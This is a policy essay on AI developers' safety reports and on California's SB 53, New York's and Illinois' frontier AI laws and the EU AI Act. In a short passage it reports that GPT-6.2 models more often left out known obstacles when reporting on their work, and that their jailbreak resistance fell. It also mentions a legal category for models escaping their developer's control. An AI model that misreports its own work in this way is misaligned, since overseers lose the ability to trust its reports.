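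OpenAI marketed GPT-6.1 Sol as nearly as capable as GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the Critical level for hacking, the highest in the company's framework. A claim of similar capability to such a dangerous model is a reason for strong safeguards and fresh hacking tests, especially if Sol is also much cheaper.

### How quickly old results expire

OpenAI's ratings for hacking show how quickly earlier tests can become outdated. In December 2025, the company concluded that GPT-5.2 had no plausible chance of reaching High. Twelve weeks later, its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) described GPT-5.4 Thinking as the company's first general-purpose model with safeguards for High capability in hacking. In September, GPT-6 Astra reached Critical, the higher of OpenAI's two thresholds. Under a rule that allowed six months between full assessments, the December result would still have been valid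 in May.

Version numbers also don't show whether a short update is enough. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) is a full report, with separate chapters on capabilities, safeguards and ways the model could cause harm, even though GPT-6.2 came eleven weeks after GPT-6 Astra and its number suggests a minor update. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the card's main finding, that GPT-6.2 Astra was OpenAI's first publicly released model to meet the High threshold for AI self-improvement. GPT-6.2 Sol did not meet it. Both models were also more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work, and their resistance to jailbreaks had fallen enough that OpenAI adjusted which requests they refuse. OpenAI would have missed all of these findings if it had relied on its September tests.

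The GPT-6.2 card also has a capability index, which OpenAI adapted from one by Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks into a single scale. Anthropic has its own version of the same index. A rule about "notably more capable" models could work better with a score like this than with compute, which is a poor measure of a model that improved mainly through later training. But the index is an average, so a company that used it alone to decide what to retest could overlook a jump in one dangerous skill. According to Mowshowitz, GPT-6.2's results slipped slightly on the tests for High capability in biology, while OpenAI called the two models its most capable yet at hacking.

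### The case for shorter reports

The pace of releases is the best argument for shorter safety reports. Between 3 September and 17 November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, dots, GPT-6.1 Sol, an update to Sol and Luna, GPT-6.1 Terra and the two GPT-6.2 models. That is about one release every twelve days. If each release had needed months of expert work, OpenAI would have had to delay most of them or do the work badly.

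Long reports written quickly also contain mistakes. The day after Anthropic published the Mythos Preview card, it removed a quotation it had attributed to the new model, which came from Opus 4.6. OpenAI set up a health test incorrectly and took 19 days to correct GPT-6 Astra's scores on it. Both companies did record the corrections in public change logs.

Hardly anyone reads all of this material. The card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 ran to 319 pages, and Mowshowitz reviewed it in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* after a run of very similar documents. Another review, *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, covers mainly what had changed, because cards of more than 200 pages had become so frequent. If even the most dedicated readers want to know what is different, a short update on the changes is arguably more useful than another complete report.

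Lack of resources is a weaker excuse. Anthropic published at least five system cards between late May and late September 2026, including cards for models it did not consider an advance on its best. Its cards are also fuller than those of its main rival, OpenAI. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-5.6*, called OpenAI's card for that model "a light read" by his standards and said it lacked many things that Anthropic includes. A smaller developer might struggle to keep up, but for companies of this size, publishing full reports depends on how they choose to spend their testers' time.

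### Scattered evidence and a moving baseline

Each short update is easy to read, but together they can be hard to follow. In mid-October, anyone looking for information on GPT-6 Sol had to find an appendix to another model's card and then a separate update, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026). That update covers jailbreaks, mental health, invented facts and whether the models obey restrictions, among other topics. GPT-6.1 Terra came out later that month with OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers many of the same topics. Even GPT-6 Astra's results are in two places, because OpenAI revised some of its alignment tests and put the new scores in an appendix.

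Names can add to the confusion. After the August update, ChatGPT used the new version of GPT-5.6 Sol, while Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, still used the one from July. The two versions had the same name but separate reports.

Comparing a new model only with the previous one can also hide a slow decline. In the August update, OpenAI reported how often each model responded safely to difficult requests for sexual content involving minors. The May version of GPT-5.5 Instant scored 0.991, the June version 0.939 and the new GPT-5.6 Sol 0.922. OpenAI compared Sol with the June version and found no statistically significant difference, but the failure rate had risen from about 1% to nearly 8% since the May version. The original GPT-5.5 Instant had scored only 0.829, so scores have not fallen with every release, and they also vary somewhat from run to run. OpenAI included the older scores in the update,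 so readers can judge the trend.

Readers can't compare scores across most cards, because the tests change. OpenAI warns that scores from earlier cards are generally not comparable with new ones. Before releasing GPT-5.4, it replaced the StrongReject test, on which GPT-4.1 had done badly, with a harder one in which the attacker adapts over a long conversation. By the time of GPT-5.5, it had also suspended one of the two monitoring tests on which GPT-5.2 had clearly got worse, because the grading was unreliable. Both changes improved the testing, but they make it harder to tell whether an old weakness has gone away.

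### Four options compared

The table sets out what each kind of report lets an outsider check on the day of release.

| Option | Examples | What a reader can check | What a reader has to take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| No document | GPT-4.1 | Only general benchmarks and the model's behaviour in use | Whether the company tested for severe dangers at all |
| Reliance on earlier results | Gemini 3.8 Flash; GPT-5.5 Pro for most tests | The earlier model's results, if the company published them in full | That the new model or setting adds no danger |
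| Short update with fresh tests | GPT-5.2; the August versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna | New scores beside those of recent models, including any that got worse | That older safeguards still suit the new model, and that the company left out no important test |
| Full report | Claude Opus 5.5; GPT-6.2 | New scores, the decision on each threshold and the reasons for it | That the company ran its tests well and reported them fairly |

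For most updates, the third option is the best compromise if the company does a few things that OpenAI and Anthropic have done only some of the time. Automated tests take little enough work to run on every release. Tests for severe dangers take more, and a company can reasonably skip them if the new model is clearly weaker than a recently tested one that was far from any threshold. Neither GPT-6.2 nor Opus 5.5 met that condition.

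The update should also give scores for both the immediate predecessor and the last model that had a full report. When a test changes, the company should run both the old and new versions for at least one release. For a new setting on an unchanged model, such as GPT-5.5 Pro, the update might take a page or two.

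## What the law now requires of new and modified models

No American law required a company to choose one of these options over another until California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. Similar laws take effect in New York and Illinois on 1 January 2027, and the EU has its own rules. The three states define a frontier model by its training compute, so a developer cannot exempt a model by pointing to a stronger one, an argument OpenAI made about GPT-4.1. But developers usually keep the compute figure secret, and they still decide when an updated model has changed enough to need a report.

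### How California came to legislate

In 2024 California's legislature passed a much stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have prohibited the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September and asked a group of academics for advice. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), found "systemic opacity in key areas" of the industry. It listed testing before release among the subjects outsiders lacked information about, and proposed a "trust but verify" approach.

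Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. In the act's opening section, lawmakers acknowledged that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but found that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient" to protect the public (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). They concluded that reporting had to be mandatory and standardised.

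That finding fits GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro well, but lawmakers did not name any model or company in it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a long analysis for a hearing on 11 September 2025, doesn't mention either release. The committee observed only that model cards "vary widely in detail and depth", which can make some models look safer than others. *What They Are Saying*, a press release from the office of the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, doesn't mention them either. It presents SB 53 as a way to turn the voluntary commitments of Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic into law. The late and missing reports of that spring may have influenced lawmakers, but these documents don't establish that they did.

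Anthropic supported the bill, telling the committee that without a law, companies with increasingly powerful models could face growing incentives to cut back on safety and disclosure in order to compete.

Lawmakers narrowed the bill considerably before passing it. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, they cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and dropped all models below the compute threshold. They also removed the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covers and the independent audits that would have begun in 2030. According to its earlier *SB 53* analysis, from July, the committee had chosen 2030 to give a young auditing industry time to grow.

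### Which models SB 53 covers

Under SB 53, a frontier model is a general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes the developer makes to an earlier model. If a company trains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and later uses another 2 × 10²⁵ to improve its reasoning, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶, so the improved version is a frontier model even though the original was not. The act doesn't specify whether to count the compute used to generate a smaller model's training data with a larger model, which could determine whether the act covers some smaller models.

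The law counts a model as a frontier model if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations, regardless of how the model compares with its rivals. Some models that experts consider frontier therefore fall outside the law. In March 2025, Bommasani and colleagues gave Alibaba's QwQ-32B as an example of a frontier model. It has about 32 billion parameters, the numbers that a developer adjusts during training. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token of text, so QwQ-32B would have needed more than 500 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶ operations. Developers at the time were training on a small fraction of that.

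The gap may also include models that their own developers consider dangerous. If Epoch AI's lower estimate for GPT-4.5 is right, it was below the California threshold, and GPT-5 very likely was too. Yet OpenAI treated GPT-5's reasoning version as High capability in biology and chemistry.

A developer's duties also depend on its revenue. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. It must publish a safety framework and a full report on each new frontier model. A smaller developer of a frontier model must publish only basic facts about the model.

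### When a developer owes a report

A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Deploying a model means making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software, unless the primary purpose of the access is to develop or evaluate the model.

Calling a release "experimental" therefore makes no difference by itself. A company can give an unreleased model to METR, or to a few hundred known testers, without publishing anything. But if it opened the model to the public for free, it would struggle to argue that it was mainly evaluating it. This standard is close to the definition of deployment that the UK parliamentarians wanted Google to adopt.

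The word "substantially" leaves developers more discretion. SB 53 doesn't define the word or set a minimum amount of change. It requires a large developer to describe in its framework how it decides that a model has changed enough to need new disclosures. Companies could choose different criteria, such as a certain gain on their weapons tests or a new training run.

Still, the developer has to write down its rule and follow it, because SB 53 allows fines for developers that break their own frameworks. If it makes a material change to its framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. In April 2025, Steven Adler accused OpenAI of quietly dropping a testing promise. If OpenAI dropped one now and the change was material, it would have to publish its reasons.

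### What goes into the report

Every frontier developer must include its website, a way for people to contact it, the release date, the languages and kinds of output that the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarise:

- its assessments of catastrophic risk from the model under its framework;
- the results of those assessments;
- the extent to which outside evaluators took part;
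- any other steps it took to follow the framework for that model.

A system card or model card that contains this information counts as the report. The developer doesn't have to run any particular test, since it summarises only the assessments its own framework calls for. If the framework allows the developer to rely on an earlier model, it can report the comparison and its conclusion, much as Google did for most of its Flash models. The developer also doesn't have to disclose its testers' names, individual scores or the model's training compute. Readers who find no report for a new model therefore can't tell whether the company has broken the law or the model was too small for the law to apply.

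SB 53 also covers a narrower range of harms than a typical system card. It addresses catastrophic risks, meaning foreseeable and material risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A risk counts only if it involves the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. Invented facts, bias and most of the everyday misuse that SplxAI tested for in GPT-4.1 don't qualify.

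California lawmakers set a far lower threshold for severity than OpenAI did in its Preparedness Framework, where severe harm starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries. A model could fall well short of OpenAI's threshold and still pose a catastrophic risk under California law.

Before publishing, developers may remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger security. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full version for five years. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from a frontier model, though reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt. A company would now be taking a legal risk if it told reporters such a model was harmless when its own tests suggested otherwise.

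### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally differed considerably from SB 53. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the version that New York's legislature passed in 2025 did not require a transparency report for each model, but allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December but complained that it would impose broad duties on large models "without adequate specificity". She had already agreed on changes with the legislature, and she signed them on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

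The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) copies California's law almost word for word on the compute threshold, the meaning of "deploy", substantial modifications and the contents of the report. It is somewhat stricter on other points. Large developers must describe "in detail" how they handle each subject in their frameworks, including how they decide that a model is substantially modified. They must also report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

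New York also has a new office in its Department of Financial Services to carry out the law. Developers fund the office through fees, and it can issue regulations, according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*. It might therefore be able to clarify what "substantially" means, whereas SB 53 gives no California agency a comparable power. Fines under New York's law can reach $1 million for a first violation.

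Illinois became the first state to require independent safety audits of frontier developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The law's reporting duty, like California's, applies to each "new or substantially modified" frontier model, according to JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026).

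The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in an engrossed version from before the signing, would require a large developer to hire an auditor every year from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after the developer first qualifies if that is later. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor gets access to all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents, and examines whether the company has met its duties on frameworks and release reports. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the findings.

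An auditor with this access could presumably ask how much compute went into a model that had no report, or why the company decided an update was not substantial. Outsiders have not been able to check either point for GPT-4.1 or the Flash models.

The engrossed bill differs from California's law in two smaller ways. Developers would have to provide their risk summaries in a machine-readable format, and the exception to its definition of "deploy" also covers access for research. Calling a public trial research would not exempt it unless research were its primary purpose. According to Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments, the maximum fines under the signed act are $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

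### The EU's rules

The EU's AI Act has a threshold ten times lower. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations, and its recitals include the compute used to generate synthetic training data. A developer has to notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold. It can argue that its model is an exception, but the Commission decides. Companies therefore have much less control over the decision than under the American laws, and the regulator, at least, should know which models exceed the threshold.

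The Commission can also apply these requirements to models below the threshold, and a scientific panel can alert it to such models. The grounds include benchmark results, the size of the training data and a reach of at least 10,000 registered business users, according to a passage from the California Report quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. A model's popularity can therefore affect what the EU requires of its developer. Dominik Jurinčić of SplxAI thought popularity should also have affected what OpenAI published about GPT-4.1.

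A voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have signed, gives developers a way to show that they comply. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) turns the Code into a sample policy for an imaginary company. The company assesses a model fully before putting it on the market, and again when its abilities, tendencies or conditions of use change materially. It reassesses its most capable model at least every six months, with some exceptions. During development it runs lighter tests, for example after each doubling of effective compute.

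The results go into a Model Report for the EU's AI Office. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) says the report must also describe how the company has used the model and expects it to be used, including in developing other models. But the public may see only a summary. The Office of Senator Scott Wiener cited this difference when promoting SB 53, whose reports are less detailed than the EU's but public.

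The European Commission considers a model's lifecycle to begin with its large pre-training run. Under a guideline that METR quotes, anything the developer later builds on that run "forms part of the same model's lifecycle rather than giving rise to new models". The developer must assess risk throughout that lifecycle, so it gains little by arguing that an update is not a new model.

The Code has a lighter route for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must normally have been through the full process itself, with risks that its developer found acceptable, and the developer must know it well enough to make the comparison. The new model then has to meet three conditions:

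- it raises no materially different scenario for causing the harm in question;
- it scores no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from differences too small to matter for the risk;
- it has no known difference in its abilities, tendencies or safeguards that would be likely to increase the risk.

The developer makes this comparison separately for each risk. In METR's sample policy, a model that qualifies doesn't need outside evaluators, and one that qualifies for every risk doesn't need the six-monthly reassessment. Google made the same kind of argument for its Flash models, but here benchmark scores are required. Because the comparison also covers safeguards, a company can't rely on lower intelligence alone, the way Johannes Heidecke did when he compared GPT-4.1 with o3.

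### Four releases under these laws

The table applies the rules to four releases as if every rule had been in force at the time, but only Gemini 3.6 Flash came out after SB 53 took effect. Under the AI Act as adopted, models on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

| Release | California, New York and Illinois | EU | What the answer turns on |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Report due on release day if training took more than 10²⁶ operations | Presumed to pose systemic risk; full assessment and Model Report | Undisclosed compute in the states |
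| GPT-4.1 | The same; being weaker than o3 is no excuse | Probably the same; lighter route doubtful because its safeguards were weaker than o3's | Undisclosed compute; "substantially", if OpenAI called it an update |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, experimental version | The same; report due on 25 March 2025 | Probably the same, before release on the EU market | Undisclosed compute |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | The same, if it was new or substantially modified | If over the threshold, probably part of an earlier Gemini model's lifecycle, with a continuing duty to assess | Undisclosed compute; "substantially"; unpublished scores on biology |

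The system card OpenAI published on the day it released GPT-4.5 would probably have met the American states' requirement, whether or not the model was over the threshold.

Had the current law applied to GPT-4.1, OpenAI's duty to publish a report would have depended on how much compute it used to train the model, a figure it has not published. Above 10²⁶ operations, the company would have had to publish a report on 14 April 2025, whatever it meant by "frontier". It might have tried to present GPT-4.1 as a minor update to GPT-4o, but that would have been hard to defend after a gain of 21 points on SWE-bench Verified. Below the threshold, it would not have had to publish a report and would have released the model without one, as it did.

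If Gemini 2.5 Pro was over the threshold, the law would have required Google to publish the first model card 22 days earlier than it did. The card might also have been inadequate, because a large developer must state how much outsiders were involved in its assessments, and Google's card did not mention them. Google could still have withheld the outside testers' names, as it did until August.

Google's card for Gemini 3.6 Flash may well satisfy SB 53 if the company's framework allows the comparison with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The EU's lighter route would be harder to justify from the published scores, because Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 21 points higher than its reference model on MLE-Bench, which is relevant to the risk of AI automating its own development. Google would also have to show the AI Office scores on biological weapons that the card omits.

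### Enforcement and federal pressure

In California, only the attorney general can sue for the fine, which depends on the severity of the violation and can't exceed $1 million. That is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company that barely qualifies as large, and trivial for OpenAI or Google. SB 53 sets no such fine for smaller frontier developers, though they must also publish a basic report.

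Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Whistleblowers may be the most useful of these. Employees who work on safety incidents, some of whom may know how much compute a model took, can report a violation of SB 53 to the attorney general, and their employers are not allowed to retaliate.

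From 1 January 2027, the attorney general must publish summaries of these employees' reports. The summaries will be anonymous and combine all the cases, so they may show that staff have raised concerns without showing which model lacked an adequate safety report.

The EU can impose much heavier penalties. As adopted, the AI Act allowed the Commission, from 2 August 2026, to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

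American state laws also face pressure from Washington. In July 2025, after a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation failed, SB 53 co-sponsor Encode called on California to act. Two months later, *How California's AI safety proposal could pose more risks* (Albergotti, 2025) reported that the White House saw the bill as another reason to push for a federal block. When Newsom signed the bill, he justified a state law partly by "the absence of a comprehensive federal framework" (quoted in the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*).

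President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, and New York and Illinois both later passed their own AI laws. But SB 53 expressly doesn't apply where federal law preempts it, so Congress could still undo much of what the states have done.

### Objections to the thresholds and reports

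When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he made a strong argument against a compute threshold. He warned that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. The law he signed a year later has the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

In SB 53, lawmakers acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in future and might then need further legislation. Bommasani and colleagues call thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools", and recommend that governments be ready to change both a threshold's value and what it measures. One practical advantage of a compute threshold is that a developer can't avoid the reporting duty by deciding that its model is harmless.

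Business groups objected more to the revenue threshold. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations told the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that the law should focus on a model's risk rather than its developer's size, and cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as proof that small firms can build powerful models. The California Report gives them some support, since it advises against general thresholds based on a developer's size. The argument for the threshold is that small companies can less easily afford a full assessment, and that SB 53 still requires them to report serious incidents. But neither point does much to reduce the risk if a small company builds a dangerous model.

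The same groups argued that a $1 million fine for what might be a paperwork error was excessive, and asked for at least 60 days to correct mistakes. They also feared that disclosures could expose trade secrets or help attackers. These objections are weak because the summaries of risk assessments are short, companies can redact them, and leading developers already publish much longer documents. Albergotti describes a broader worry among AI companies that a modest reporting law would be the first step towards onerous regulation.

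The most serious weakness of the state laws is that outsiders can't easily verify which models are over the threshold. California does not require developers to publish how much compute they used to train a model. SB 53 does direct the state's Department of Technology to review the definition of a frontier model every year and to consider whether people outside the company can check that a model meets it. The department's first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027.
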